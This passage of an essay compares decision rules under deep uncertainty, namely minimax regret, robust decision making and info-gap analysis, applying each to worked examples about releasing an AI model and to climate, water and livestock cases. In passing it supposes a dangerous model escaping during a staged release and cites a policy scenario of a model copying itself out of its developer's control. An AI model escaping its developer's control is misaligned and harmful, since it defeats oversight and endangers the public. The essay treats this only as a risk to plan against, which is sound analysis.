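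Manski generally answers objections based on consistency by saying that consistency is not his goal. Dominitz and Manski say they want decision theory to improve the decisions people actually make. They contrast this with the axiomatic tradition, which values consistent behaviour across hypothetical choices "as a virtue per se". On their view, the developer faces one real list of options, and what it would have chosen from another list is irrelevant.

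This reply has some merit. If open release is possible, a developer who withholds a safe model does forgo 420.5 units, and a measure of forgone benefit should reflect that. The reply is less convincing when people disagree about which options belong on the list. Open release might be illegal, contrary to the company's published policy, or something no director would vote for. Someone has to decide which of these reasons is enough to remove it from the list, and in the example that decision determines whether the public gets the model. A developer that uses the rule should therefore fix its list of options before the test results arrive, for the same reason that it should fix alpha.

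### Milnor's conditions

Each of the other classical rules has its own oddity, as the mathematician John Milnor showed in *Games Against Nature* (1954). He set out ten conditions that a rule for choosing without probabilities might be expected to meet, and tested four rules against them: maximin, Hurwicz's weighted average of the worst and best outcomes, minimax regret, and a rule usually credited to Laplace that gives every state the same probability. All four meet six of the conditions, such as ranking an option higher if its outcome is better in every state, but they differ on the other four.

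| Condition | Equal probabilities | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option leaves the ranking of the old ones unchanged | Meets | Meets | Meets | Breaks |
| Adding the same amount to every option in one state changes nothing | Meets | Breaks | Breaks | Meets |
| Listing the same state twice changes nothing | Breaks | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| An even mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either | Meets | Meets | Breaks | Meets |

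Suppose a fund will pay the developer 20,000 if the model is dangerous, whatever the developer does. The payment is the same for every option, so it gives no reason to choose one over another and leaves the regrets unchanged. But it changes the worst outcomes to 100 for wide release, 40 for limited release and 0 for withholding, so a developer following Wald's maximin would switch from withholding to wide release. A supporter of maximin might reply that the fund has made danger less frightening, but this doesn't explain why it should make release more attractive than withholding.

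A developer who assigns equal probabilities to "safe" and "dangerous" withholds the model. If the states are instead listed as thirty equally likely ways for the model to be safe and one for it to be dangerous, the probability of danger falls to 3.2% and limited release ranks first. Hurwicz's rule goes wrong when two bets pay 10 in different states and neither pays in a third. Tossing a coin to choose between the bets has an expected payoff of 5 in each of the first two states and 0 in the third. This looks at least as good as either bet, but for any alpha below 1 it scores half as much.

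Milnor proved that no rule can meet all ten conditions. The conditions shared by all four rules, together with the first two in the table, leave only the rule that assigns equal probabilities to the states, and that rule fails the third. Expected value with unequal probabilities avoids this impossibility only by dropping the shared condition that relabelling the states must not matter. So breaking a condition isn't enough to reject minimax regret, and a critic has to argue that this condition matters more than the others. Sensitivity to the list of options seems a more serious fault for a company choosing between release policies than for a doctor choosing between two standard treatments, because companies can invent new options.

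Under minimax regret, one of the six shared conditions prevents a new option from changing the ranking unless it does better than every existing option in at least one state. Open release did, because it was worth 470 if the model was safe. A developer can therefore prevent such changes by starting with a list that includes the best available option for every state. The developer would then have to admit at the outset how much a very permissive release might be worth.

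### Giving some probabilities less influence

Minimax regret treats both ends of the range as fully possible and everything outside it as impossible, but few evaluators would say that 5% is possible and 5.1% isn't. Dominitz and Manski propose softening this boundary by giving each state a degree of membership, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how far it belongs on the list of possible states. Unlike probabilities, these numbers don't have to add up to 1. The decision-maker multiplies the regret in each state by that state's degree of membership and picks the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

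For the developer who can only release widely or withhold, suppose that probabilities up to 1.5% have full membership and those above 1.5% and up to 5% have a membership of 0.2. Wide release has a regret of 51.5 at 1.5% and a weighted regret of 81 at 5%. Both are below the regret of 89.9 from withholding, so the developer releases. If the membership were 0.3, the weighted regret at 5% would be 121.5, and the developer would withhold.

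They propose three tests for a rule of this kind. The rule should never rank an option below one that is no better in any state and worse in some. It should ignore impossible states. And if it already favours the option that is best in some state, raising that state's membership should not make it favour a different option. Weighted regret passes all three tests, but weighted maximin can fail the last two. If every outcome is positive, an impossible state has zero weight, so its weighted outcome is zero and it becomes the worst case for every option.

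The idea also lets the developer represent a danger that nobody has listed. Dominitz and Manski let a decision-maker set bounds on how much better one option might be than another in an unlisted state. Suppose the range is 0.1% to 1.5%, so the developer would release widely, but withholding could be up to 10,000 units better in an unlisted state. If that state has a membership of 0.01, wide release has a weighted regret of 100 there and the developer withholds. If the membership is 0.005, the weighted regret is 50 and the developer releases widely.

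It is unclear what would justify choosing 0.01 over 0.005. Evaluators who could not agree on a probability would have to agree on a number that plays a very similar role. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to assign such a number to an unlisted state, and they plan to ask real decision makers whether they can.

### Climate policy across a hundred models

Two 2026 studies apply minimax regret to problems with many possible models. One, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026), uses models that link the economy to the climate. Experts disagree about how to build these models and cannot say how likely each is to be right. The paper combines five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two assumptions about when countries can start removing carbon dioxide from the air,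 and five estimates of the damage from warming, for a total of 100 model structures.

For each of the 100 structures, they calculated the path of emissions cuts from 2020 to 2300 that would be best if that structure were correct. They ran each of the resulting 100 policies in all 100 structures and recorded how much worse it did in each one than the policy designed for that structure. Within a structure, they averaged over the uncertain parameters, for which they had probabilities, and they used regret only for the disagreement between structures.

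The minimax-regret policy reaches net-zero emissions by 2050. About 80% of the candidates take longer, and 30% take until after 2100. Rennels and colleagues also calculated the path with the best average result when every structure has the same probability, and it reaches net zero nearly thirty years later than the minimax-regret policy. Across the 100 structures, peak warming under the minimax-regret policy averages 2.2°C and never exceeds 2.6°C, while under all the candidates together it averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C.

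This is because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes on average four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as big. The difference comes mainly from structures in which warming permanently slows economic growth. The finding does not depend entirely on the single worst case, since the policy with the smallest average regret also reaches zero in 2050.

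But a few models still have a great deal of influence. One damage estimate originally had cold countries such as Mongolia and Finland eventually gaining thousands of times their normal national income from warming. Rennels and colleagues capped these gains at five times normal income. Without the cap, the largest regrets might well have come from cutting emissions too fast. Anyone applying the rule to AI would have to make similar judgements about which extreme models to keep.

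The study largely avoids the problem that regret depends on which options are listed, because it includes the best policy for every structure. Adding another path could hardly raise the standard of comparison. However, the study tests only those 100 paths, and a compromise that is best in no structure might have a smaller largest regret than any of them. Its policies also cannot change as people learn more about the climate, and Rennels and colleagues leave policies that can for later work.

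### Dividing computing power before knowing what works

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies the rule to an AI laboratory under a regulator. In the starting allocation, the laboratory uses 50% of its computing power for research that makes models more capable, 5% for research that makes them safer, and 45% for serving customers. At full speed, going from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts takes 18 months, and the probability of a catastrophe during that time is 75%. Gan took these figures from a scenario and does not present them as estimates.

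The regulator wants more safety research, but customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no advance in capability may be delayed by more than 12 months. The regulator also has to fix the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive the research is, whether its results carry over to stronger models, whether safety work benefits from growing computing power, whether it also makes models more capable, and whether the danger continues after the 18 months. For each possibility, regret is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is than it would be if the regulator had known which possibility was true and chosen from the same set of fixed shares.

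In the ten of 13 cases where safety work does not speed up capability, the regulator's uncertainty causes very little regret, at most 0.15 percentage points with the 11.5% limit and 0.28 points across all the limits Gan tried. The other three cases are worse, with a largest regret of 5.90 points if customers can use the freed computing power as soon as the 18 months end. Finding out in advance whether safety work speeds up capability would reduce this to zero, while finding out whether safety research is weak would leave it unchanged. The method can therefore identify which uncertainty is worth resolving.

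The preferred shares depend on whether customers can use the computing power immediately afterwards. If they can, the regulator keeps capability research at 50% and takes the computing power for extra safety work from customers. If they can't, the regulator cuts capability research to 41%. The largest regret is then 4.86 points, compared with 8.92 for the best rule that takes computing power only from customers.

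Gan points out that the danger can be large even when the regret is small. If the danger continues after the 18 months, the chosen shares leave a 99.25% probability of catastrophe, but their regret is tiny because every other permitted split does almost as badly. A regulator who looked only at the regrets would conclude that the choice was nearly perfect.

That case also shows that regret depends heavily on which options are listed. Gan measures regret against a better-informed regulator who has the same budget and deadline, so the list leaves out stopping development altogether. If stopping were possible and removed most of the danger, the regret of every listed split could rise from a fraction of a point to tens of points.

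## Testing options across many futures (robust decision making)

Analysts using robust decision making look for the circumstances in which each option fails, then use them to design better options, whereas maximin, alpha-maxmin and minimax regret choose from a fixed list. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, developed the method from the 1990s onwards. They call a strategy robust if it does well, compared with the alternatives, in a wide range of plausible futures. In info-gap analysis, robustness instead means how wrong an estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable.

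The method grew out of an argument at RAND about computer models of war. After Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the British fleet needed weeks to get there, and everyone already knew which forces each side had. Sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the outcome. The modellers declined, saying their models were meant to give "insight". The sceptics asked what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the predictions. One answer, which robust decision making adopts, is that analysts can still use an unreliable model to find which assumptions would make a plan fail.

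### The procedure

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* presents the method as a loop of four steps, which the participants repeat until they settle on a strategy. Counting the redesign of options separately gives five:

1. **Frame the decision.** The participants list their goals, their options, the facts they are unsure of, and a model that links these together.
2. **Run every option through many futures.** A future is one complete set of assumptions. A computer calculates how each option turns out in each future, and Farber reports that an analysis may cover anywhere from a few hundred to hundreds of thousands of cases.
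3. **Find the failures.** The participants set a standard, which can be absolute, such as a budget, or relative, such as a limit on regret. An algorithm then looks for a short description of the futures in which an option misses the standard. This step is called scenario discovery.
4. **Revise the options.** The new options are often adaptive, which means that they specify what to do now, which signs to watch for, and what to do if those signs appear.
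5. **Show the trade-offs.** The analysts show what each option gains and gives up, and which beliefs about the future would justify choosing it.

In a conventional analysis, people agree on the probabilities and then calculate the best option. In robust decision making, people who disagree about the future can still agree on an option if it does acceptably well under each person's assumptions.

### The Colorado River

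The Colorado River provides water for nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the river, and seven states began a study of whether the river could meet demand over the next fifty years. Water planners usually work from one projection of demand and the statistics of past river flows, but a warming climate makes past flows a poor guide to future ones. The bureau asked RAND to test robust decision making on the problem and then adopted it for the study.

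The analysts combined many possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two ways of operating the reservoirs, which produced 23,508 futures. Some of the flow sequences came from historical records and evidence of ancient climates, and others from climate models. The bureau's planning model simulated the reservoirs and water users month by month in each future.

One of the goals was to keep Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above an elevation of 1,000 feet. Scenario discovery showed that current management was vulnerable if the Colorado River's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. The historical record already contained such conditions, so they were not just a product of climate models.

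The participants then assembled four packages of measures, including conservation, reuse of wastewater and desalination. In the simulation, a manager checked two reservoir levels and the last five years of flow, and introduced the next measure in the package whenever these dropped below set values. In futures with a declining supply, the two most protective packages cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package that favoured environmental measures cost between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion a year but protected Lake Mead less well.

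After the study, the region went ahead with developing the measures that carried the least regret. A follow-up analysis compared adaptive plans with two fixed ones. Current management did badly in dry futures, and building everything did badly in wet ones. The adaptive plans did reasonably well in both, although they still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. The analysis found that if the probability of a severe decline in supply was around 30%, the listed measures would probably be insufficient and the region would need larger changes, such as new pricing or water markets.

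### Fifteen futures for one release

The release example has mostly assumed that widely releasing a dangerous model loses 10,000, but the developer doesn't know that figure either. Suppose the loss could be 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 and the probability of danger could be 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5%, which gives 15 futures. Suppose also that limited release always loses a tenth as much as wide release. Each cell in the table shows how far wide release, limited release and withholding, in that order, fall short of the best option's expected value.

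| Probability of danger | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 | Loss of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 / 59.0 / 98.9 | 0 / 50.9 / 89.9 | 30.1 / 0 / 30.0 |
| 0.5% | 0 / 55.2 / 94.5 | 0 / 14.7 / 49.5 | 400.5 / 10.2 / 0 |
| 1% | 0 / 50.4 / 89.0 | 30.6 / 0 / 29.6 | 901 / 60.4 / 0 |
| 2% | 0 / 40.8 / 78.0 | 121.2 / 0 / 19.2 | 1,902 / 160.8 / 0 |
| 5% | 0 / 12.0 / 45.0 | 405 / 12.0 / 0 | 4,905 / 462 / 0 |

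Suppose an option passes in a future if it comes within 60 units of the best option in that future. Limited release then fails in the three futures where the loss is 100,000 and the probability of danger is at least 1%.

Wide release fails in six futures, which are harder to describe. The description "a loss of at least 10,000 and a probability of at least 2%" covers four futures, and wide release fails in all of them, but it misses the other two failures. Lowering the probability to 0.5% brings in all six failures, along with two futures in which wide release passes. Scenario discovery algorithms involve the same trade-off on a larger scale. A description's coverage is the share of all failures that it captures, and its density is the share of the futures it captures that are failures. The first description has a coverage of 67% and a density of 100%, and the second has 100% and 75%.

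A better description uses the product of the probability and the loss from wide release. Wide release passes if the product is 100 or less, limited release if it is 500 or less, and withholding if it is 50 or more. Only the product matters, so two evaluators could disagree about both the probability and the loss and still agree on which options are acceptable. The developer didn't need to know the probability of any of the futures to find these thresholds.

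Choosing an option by counting the futures in which it passes is harder to defend, because the count depends on the tolerance, the largest shortfall still treated as a pass.

| Tolerance | Wide release | Limited release | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 50 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| 60 | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| 100 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

Lowering the tolerance from 60 to 50 moves limited release from first place to last. It has the highest count without a tie only for tolerances between about 55 and 90. Limited release of a safe model is worth 60 units less than wide release, so with a tolerance of 60 that loss never counts as a failure. With a tolerance of 100, the benefit lost by withholding doesn't count either, so withholding can't fail in any future. Choosing the tolerance therefore amounts to deciding how much lost benefit is acceptable, which is much of what the developer was trying to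 work out.

The choice of futures matters just as much. At a tolerance of 60, if the five futures with a loss of 1,000 are left out, withholding passes in 9 of the remaining 10 and limited release passes in 7. If the five with a loss of 100,000 are left out instead, limited release passes in all 10 and withholding in only 5.

Counting also treats the futures as equally likely. Futures with a 5% probability of danger count as much as those with a 0.1% probability, and futures with a loss of 100,000 count as much as those with a loss of 1,000, although nobody has argued for these weights. Counting ignores the size of a failure, so missing the standard by 0.4 units counts the same as missing it by 402. A developer who believed that the 15 futures were equally likely would calculate an average expected value of −24.3 for limited release and 0 for withholding, and would withhold, whereas the count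 at a tolerance of 60 favours limited release.

### The practitioners' reply

Practitioners accept much of this. They say that no measure of robustness is best in all circumstances and that different measures can rank the same options differently. Participants therefore choose the measure when they frame the decision, and can change it later. Practitioners often use the counts to start a discussion of trade-offs rather than to rank the options. They see spacing the futures evenly as a way to explore the possibilities without missing unusual combinations, not as a claim that the futures are equally likely.

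The evaluators can also bring probabilities back in at the end, when it is clear which ones matter. Limited release fails only where the loss is 100,000 and the probability of danger is at least 1%. If the developer spreads weight evenly over those three futures, and evenly over the other twelve, limited release has a higher expected value than withholding as long as the three together have less than about a 10% chance. Weighting all fifteen futures equally would make that chance 20%. The evaluators still have to judge whether it is above or below 10%, but they can focus on that question instead of debating every probability.

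An early RAND study of climate policy similarly used 1,611 futures to compare a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax plus subsidies for clean technology. It mapped which policy did better for each combination of the probabilities of serious climate damage and of obstacles to the spread of new technology. The tax alone was better only if both probabilities were fairly low. The researchers then used a search algorithm to look for a plausible future that contradicted this conclusion, and it found none. This partly answers the worry that analysts choose futures that suit them, although the algorithm could search only within the model the researchers had built.

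The strongest part of the reply is that robust decision making aims to improve the options. In a staged release, for example, the developer starts with vetted users and opens access to everyone if monitoring finds no danger. Suppose the delay lowers the value of a safe model from 100 to 80, and monitoring catches a dangerous model nine times in ten. When monitoring catches the danger, the loss is limited to that of limited release. Otherwise, the developer widens access and suffers the full loss. Staged release then passes in 12 of the 15 futures whether the tolerance is 60, 50 or 20, so the choice of tolerance matters much less.

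However, staged release adds an assumption about how well monitoring works. If monitoring caught only half of the dangerous models, staged release would pass in 10 futures at a tolerance of 60, two fewer than limited release. Staged release also doesn't help in the three futures where limited release fails. Monitoring might come too late for a model that could escape during the first stage. The next round of the procedure would have to include the quality of monitoring among the uncertain factors.

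A philosophical objection remains to counting the futures in which an option does well. People presumably want an option that does well in many futures because it is then likely to do well in the real one, but the participants were supposed to have no probabilities. If likelihood isn't the reason, it is unclear why the number of futures should matter. The objection works against counting but is weaker against the rest of the procedure, because an analyst can find out where an option fails, and whether a redesign fixes the problem, without saying how likely the failure is.

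### Whether a release has the model the method needs

The Colorado study could use a planning model that simulated the main reservoirs and water users. The grid of 15 futures only multiplies a probability by a loss, so its results come directly from the numbers the developer put in. A real analysis of a release would need a model of how users, attackers, defenders and the AI system interact, and of how each form of access changes the result.

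In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compare how AI developers analyse risk with practice in other industries. Nuclear engineers have established techniques for tracing an accident back to its possible causes and forward to its possible consequences, but risk modelling for the most capable AI systems is only beginning. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Ziosi and colleagues point to the lack of past cases.

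Cybercrime may be the best place to start. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that breaks an attack into steps, estimates the chances and costs without AI, uses test results to estimate how AI changes them, and combines the estimates into an overall risk. Researchers have applied it to nine models of cyber risk. A developer could run such a model thousands of times, varying the number of attackers, the help they get from the AI system and how quickly defenders respond. Scenario discovery could then show whether, for example, wide release fails mainly when defenders are slow. The result would cover only the kinds of attack in the model and might not apply to more capable AI systems.

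Supporters of the method can reply that the model doesn't have to be accurate. Steve Bankes, a RAND researcher, argued in 1993 that a model nobody can validate as a prediction can still be useful for exploring the consequences of different assumptions. This is true, but the RAND climate study shows that such a model can still depend heavily on data. Each of its 1,611 futures had to reproduce the economic growth and the energy technologies' market shares of the previous fifty years, and new technologies couldn't spread faster than any had in the past. These requirements excluded a great many futures. An AI catastrophe has no comparable history, so there would be much less to stop an analyst from including or excluding whatever futures she liked, and the grid shows how much depends on that choice.

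The method suits decisions with deep uncertainty, many possible options, and a situation too complicated to work out without a simulation. A release clearly meets the first condition and probably the second, since a developer can restrict access by customer, use, quantity or stage. It is also complicated enough to need a simulation, but for the most serious harms nobody knows enough to write one much better than a list of guesses. For those harms, the developer might learn nearly as much from a few written scenarios, which are also cheaper. RAND researchers acknowledge that the cost of building models puts the method out of reach of many decision makers, and suggest building simpler ones quickly from expert judgement. For AI this would mean relying on the same experts whose estimates differ so widely.

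### Its use for AI so far

Ziosi and colleagues discuss robust decision making alongside cost-benefit analysis, decision trees and methods that score options against several criteria. They conclude that the suitability of these techniques for the most capable AI systems is "largely untested and highly context-dependent". They consider cost-benefit analysis in particular poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty. They list the choice of a decision method for AI deployment as an open problem.

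Several sources recommend the method. Farber suggests both it and alpha-maxmin to US regulators. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) gives water planning, energy and coastal protection as examples of where the organisation uses it. Gan's minimax-regret study of computing power comes closer to an application, since it also compares options across many possibilities.

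The most developed proposal for using robust decision making in AI policy is Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026). Mengesha argues that policies based on forecasts fail in two ways. Either the parties can't agree on a forecast and do nothing, or they agree on one and are unprepared when it turns out to be wrong. AI companies' safety policies set out conditions under which the company will hold back a model. But each company writes its own, and the policies don't prepare companies, governments and infrastructure operators to respond together if a dangerous model gets out anyway. Mengesha offers robust decision making as an alternative to forecasts but doesn't run any simulations.

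The paper proposes a registry run by a public authority. The authority would publish a set of scenarios, such as a cyber attack that disables safety systems in biological laboratories, or a model that copies itself out of its developer's control. Companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

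The registry keeps two parts of robust decision making, the varied futures and the responses agreed in advance, and leaves out the simulation. This makes it practical now, and companies that disagree about the probability of a catastrophe could still file plans for one. But comparing written plans can show only where promises are missing or conflict, not whether a promised response would work. In the Colorado study, planners learned from the model that their measures would be inadequate in some futures. Drills could test parts of an AI plan, such as how quickly a company can withdraw access, but they can't show how much harm a dangerous model would have done by then.

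## Asking how wrong an estimate can be (info-gap analysis)

Unlike robust decision making, info-gap analysis starts from a single best estimate and tests how wrong it can be before an option stops giving an acceptable result. Yakov Ben-Haim, a mechanical engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the method. Its name refers to the gap between what a decision-maker knows and what she needs to know to decide responsibly.

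### Estimate, horizon and minimum

*Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (Ben-Haim, 2020) begins with the example of a beam supported at each end. The engineer estimates the load on each metre but doesn't know how far off the estimate may be. The beam fails if its bending moment, a measure of how strongly the load bends it, exceeds a critical value M. If the estimated load is the same all along a beam of length L, the beam can carry at most 8M/L² per metre. Its robustness, which is the safety margin, is 8M/L² minus the estimated load.

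The release example needs the same three parts:

- **A best estimate.** Suppose the developer's best estimate of p, the probability that the model is dangerous, is 0.5%.
- **A horizon of uncertainty, h.** This measures how far the truth may lie from the estimate, here as a fraction of the estimate. A horizon of h covers every p from 0.5% × (1 − h) to 0.5% × (1 + h), leaving out anything below zero. At h = 0 it contains only the estimate, and each larger horizon contains all the smaller ones. Nobody has to say how large h really is.
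- **A minimum acceptable result, m.** Here it is the lowest expected value that the developer will accept.

An option's robustness is the largest horizon within which it always meets the minimum:

robustness = max { h : the lowest expected value within horizon h is at least m }

Both kinds of release do worst at the highest p within the horizon h, where wide release is worth 49.5 − 50.5h and limited release is worth 34.8 − 5.2h. Setting each value equal to the minimum m and solving for h gives a robustness of (49.5 − m)/50.5 for wide release and (34.8 − m)/5.2 for limited release. Withholding is worth 0 at any p, so if m is 0 or less it meets the minimum however wrong the estimate is, and otherwise it never does.

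| Minimum | Wide release | Limited release | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 6.7 | Any error |
| 10 | 0.78 | 4.8 | Fails |
| 20 | 0.58 | 2.85 | Fails |
| 30 | 0.39 | 0.92 | Fails |
| 40 | 0.19 | Fails | Fails |

If the minimum is 20, wide release still meets it when the true p is up to 58% above the estimate, or 0.79%. Limited release still meets it when p is up to 285% above the estimate, or 1.92%.

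Robustness always falls as the minimum rises, and it reaches zero when the minimum equals the value predicted by the estimate. If a developer demands the predicted value of 49.5 from wide release, even the smallest underestimate of p means the result will fall short. Ben-Haim takes this as a reason to aim for a result that is good enough instead of the best predicted one, a strategy the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing.

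Limited and wide release swap ranks at a minimum of about 33, where both tolerate an error of 0.32 times the estimate. That error corresponds to a p of 0.66%, their break-even probability. Withholding therefore ranks first if the minimum is 0 or less, limited release if it is between 0 and 33, and wide release if it is between 33 and 49.5. No option meets a minimum above 49.5.

Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, expects such reversals. He describes an "innovation dilemma", in which a new option looks better than the familiar one but is much more uncertain. He advises keeping the familiar option if it reliably meets the decider's needs and switching if it can't, so in his view there is no general answer to whether one should innovate.

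The method can also handle several uncertain figures at once. Suppose the losses from releasing a dangerous model, 10,000 and 1,000, may be too low by the same fraction as p. The largest error at which wide release still meets a minimum of 0 then falls from 0.98 to 0.41, and for limited release from 6.7 to 1.8. This assumes that the developer knows the losses about as well as the probability. If the losses are much more uncertain, their horizon should widen faster, and someone has to decide how much faster.

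### Favourable surprises

The estimate may also be too pessimistic. Ben-Haim calls the matching measure opportuneness. It is the smallest error that would make a very good result possible:

opportuneness = min { h : the highest expected value within horizon h is at least w }

Here w is the hoped-for result, which Ben-Haim calls a windfall. Unlike robustness, opportuneness is better when it is small, because a slight error in the right direction is then enough to reach w. If w is 60, wide release has an opportuneness of 0.21, since it is worth 60 when p is 0.40% instead of 0.5%. Limited release can never be worth more than 40, so no error in p would make it worth 60.

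At a minimum of 20, the two measures favour different options, because limited release is more robust and wide release more opportune. Ben-Haim observes that analysts in finance often concentrate on opportunities, while those in health and technological safety concentrate on avoiding failure, and he doesn't say that one measure must always prevail. He also suggests using opportuneness to break ties, which would favour wide release at a minimum of 33, where both kinds of release are equally robust. This seems a poor way to break a tie when a catastrophe is possible, because the developer would be choosing the option with a possible loss of 10,000 on the grounds that it might turn out better than expected.

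### An application to diseased animals

Analysts have applied info-gap analysis to flood defences, nature reserves, monetary policy and the treatment of diabetes, among other subjects. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (Troffaes and Gosling, 2011) applies it to deciding how many animals to test when a herd of 250 reaches the border. Troffaes and Gosling adapted the problem from earlier work on inspecting shipping containers for invasive species.

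The unknown is the probability that any one animal is infected. A missed infection costs 10 million units. If any animal tests positive, officials destroy the whole herd, at a cost of 100,000. The cost of testing rises steeply with the number of animals tested, and testing ten costs 81,000. Since almost nothing is known about the infection probability except that it is very small, the horizon starts at zero and widens upwards.

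| Highest acceptable expected cost | Animals to test | Highest infection probability tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 2 | 0.021% |
| 3 million | 10 | 0.148% |
| 4 million | 13 | 0.216% |

A stricter limit on cost leads to fewer tests. No amount of testing keeps the expected cost below 0.5 million unless infection is very rare, and in that case testing more than two animals isn't worth the expense.

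Troffaes and Gosling also solved the problem with ordinary probabilities. With an average infection probability of 0.16%, the best number of animals to test was again ten, at an expected cost of almost exactly 3 million. The agreement doesn't surprise them, because the two analyses assumed similar amounts of uncertainty.

This is a demonstration with assumed costs, and Troffaes and Gosling don't report that any border agency used it. They fixed the cost of an outbreak, although government experts thought an unknown disease could cost Britain anywhere from £0.5 billion to £6 billion. They also mention that some European countries had considered bluetongue, a livestock disease, extremely unlikely until a few years earlier but had come to expect it every couple of years, so an estimate near zero would have been a poor starting point for those countries.

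### Sniedovich's critique

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has campaigned against the method since 2006 and calls it "voodoo decision making". His main objection, set out in *Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012), is that it combines a poor estimate with a measure suited only to small errors. Engineers had long used the same measure, called the "radius of stability", to find how far a system can depart from its normal condition before it breaks down. That makes sense if the normal condition is well known, but under deep uncertainty the estimate may be little more than a guess.

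Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, adds that info-gap analysis assigns no likelihoods to the possible values, so it gives no reason to think the truth is near the estimate. The horizon also stops widening at the first failure, so the result contains no information about values beyond that point.

Suppose a second team of evaluators estimates p at 3%. Wide release is then worth −203, limited release 8.8 and withholding 0, so no option meets the minimum of 10 even if the estimate is right. A developer who started from 0.5% would have found that limited release still meets the minimum when the estimate is off by up to 4.8 times its value. Both estimates lie well inside the range from 0.1% to 5%, and the method gives the developer no way to choose between them.

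Changing the initial estimate can also change which option ranks first. Suppose the only alternative to wide release is to withhold the model and buy a contract that costs 4 if the model is safe and pays 1,000 if it is dangerous. If the minimum acceptable value is 0, wide release is acceptable whenever p is below 0.99%, and the contract whenever p is above 0.40%. From an estimate of 0.5%, wide release remains acceptable up to a relative error of 0.98 and the contract only up to 0.20, so wide release ranks far ahead. From an estimate of 0.9%, the contract ranks first. If p is really 3%, wide release is worth −203 and the contract 26.

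The way error is measured can also change which option ranks first. With an estimate of 0.65%, wide release ranks first if error is measured as a fraction of the estimate, because it tolerates an error of 0.52, compared with 0.39 for the contract. If error is measured as the factor by which the estimate is too high or too low, the contract ranks first, because it tolerates a factor of 1.63, compared with 1.52 for wide release.

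Sniedovich's other objection is that the method is maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, under a new name. In his proof, the decider picks an option and a horizon together, and an opponent picks the worst value inside that horizon. The decider's score is the size of the horizon, and a choice is allowed only if it meets the minimum requirement whatever value the opponent picks. Maximizing that score is a maximin problem. Opportuneness instead assumes that the opponent cooperates.

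### Ben-Haim's reply

Ben-Haim says that maximin and info-gap analysis answer different questions. A decider can use maximin to find how bad the worst case is, but this helps only if she can identify a meaningful worst case. If she doesn't know the limits of what could happen, she can still use info-gap analysis to ask how wrong her models can be before the result becomes unacceptable.

This reply identifies a difference in what the decider must supply, but it doesn't refute Sniedovich's proof. Troffaes and Gosling prove that, under fairly mild conditions, each minimum corresponds to a horizon at which info-gap analysis and maximin lead to the same choice. In the release example, a minimum of 20 corresponds to a range of p that ends at 1.92%. Over that range, the lowest expected value is −94 for wide release, 20 for limited release and 0 for withholding, so a developer using maximin also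 chooses limited release. Raising the minimum from 0 to 33 lowers the top of the corresponding range from 3.85% to 0.66%. Choosing a minimum therefore has the same effect as choosing the top of the range.

The conditions can fail, and neither rule is always better. In one of Troffaes and Gosling's examples, the first option costs nothing up to a horizon of 1, and the second costs nothing up to a horizon of 2. Maximin at a horizon of 1 treats them as equal. Info-gap analysis prefers the second, and Troffaes and Gosling think any reasonable person would too. In another example, info-gap analysis treats two options as equal because they cross the acceptable cost at the same horizon, although one is cheaper at every horizon. In that case Troffaes and Gosling side with maximin, which prefers the cheaper option.

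Ben-Haim answers the charge that the method is merely local by saying that this depends on how much error an option tolerates. Confidence is justified only near the estimate if the option tolerates a small error, but over a wide area if it tolerates a very large one. He leaves the analyst to judge whether a given robustness is large.

That judgement brings back much of the original difficulty, because the developer can't tell whether tolerating an error of 2.85 times the estimate is a lot without some idea of the range p could fall in. If p may be as high as 5%, the error could be nine times the estimate, and neither kind of release meets a minimum of 0 over that range. For limited release to remain acceptable, the developer would have to lower the minimum to −12, which is the lowest expected value of limited release over the range. A developer who already has a range therefore learns little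 more from info-gap analysis.

Ben-Haim's other defence is that the more robust option is often also more likely to meet the minimum, even when nobody knows the probabilities. For example, an option with a certain outcome is sure to succeed if that outcome meets the minimum and sure to fail if it doesn't, so a decider comparing it with an uncertain option can always pick the one at least as likely to succeed.

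In the release example, this defence works well for the two kinds of release, because both get worse as p rises. At a minimum of 20, limited release succeeds whenever wide release does, and also when p is between 0.79% and 1.92%. Limited release is therefore at least as likely to succeed whatever anyone believes about p, and the ranking is the same wherever the estimate lies, provided at least one of them meets the minimum there. Sniedovich's objection is much stronger against the contract, because the contract fails when p is low and wide release fails when p is high.

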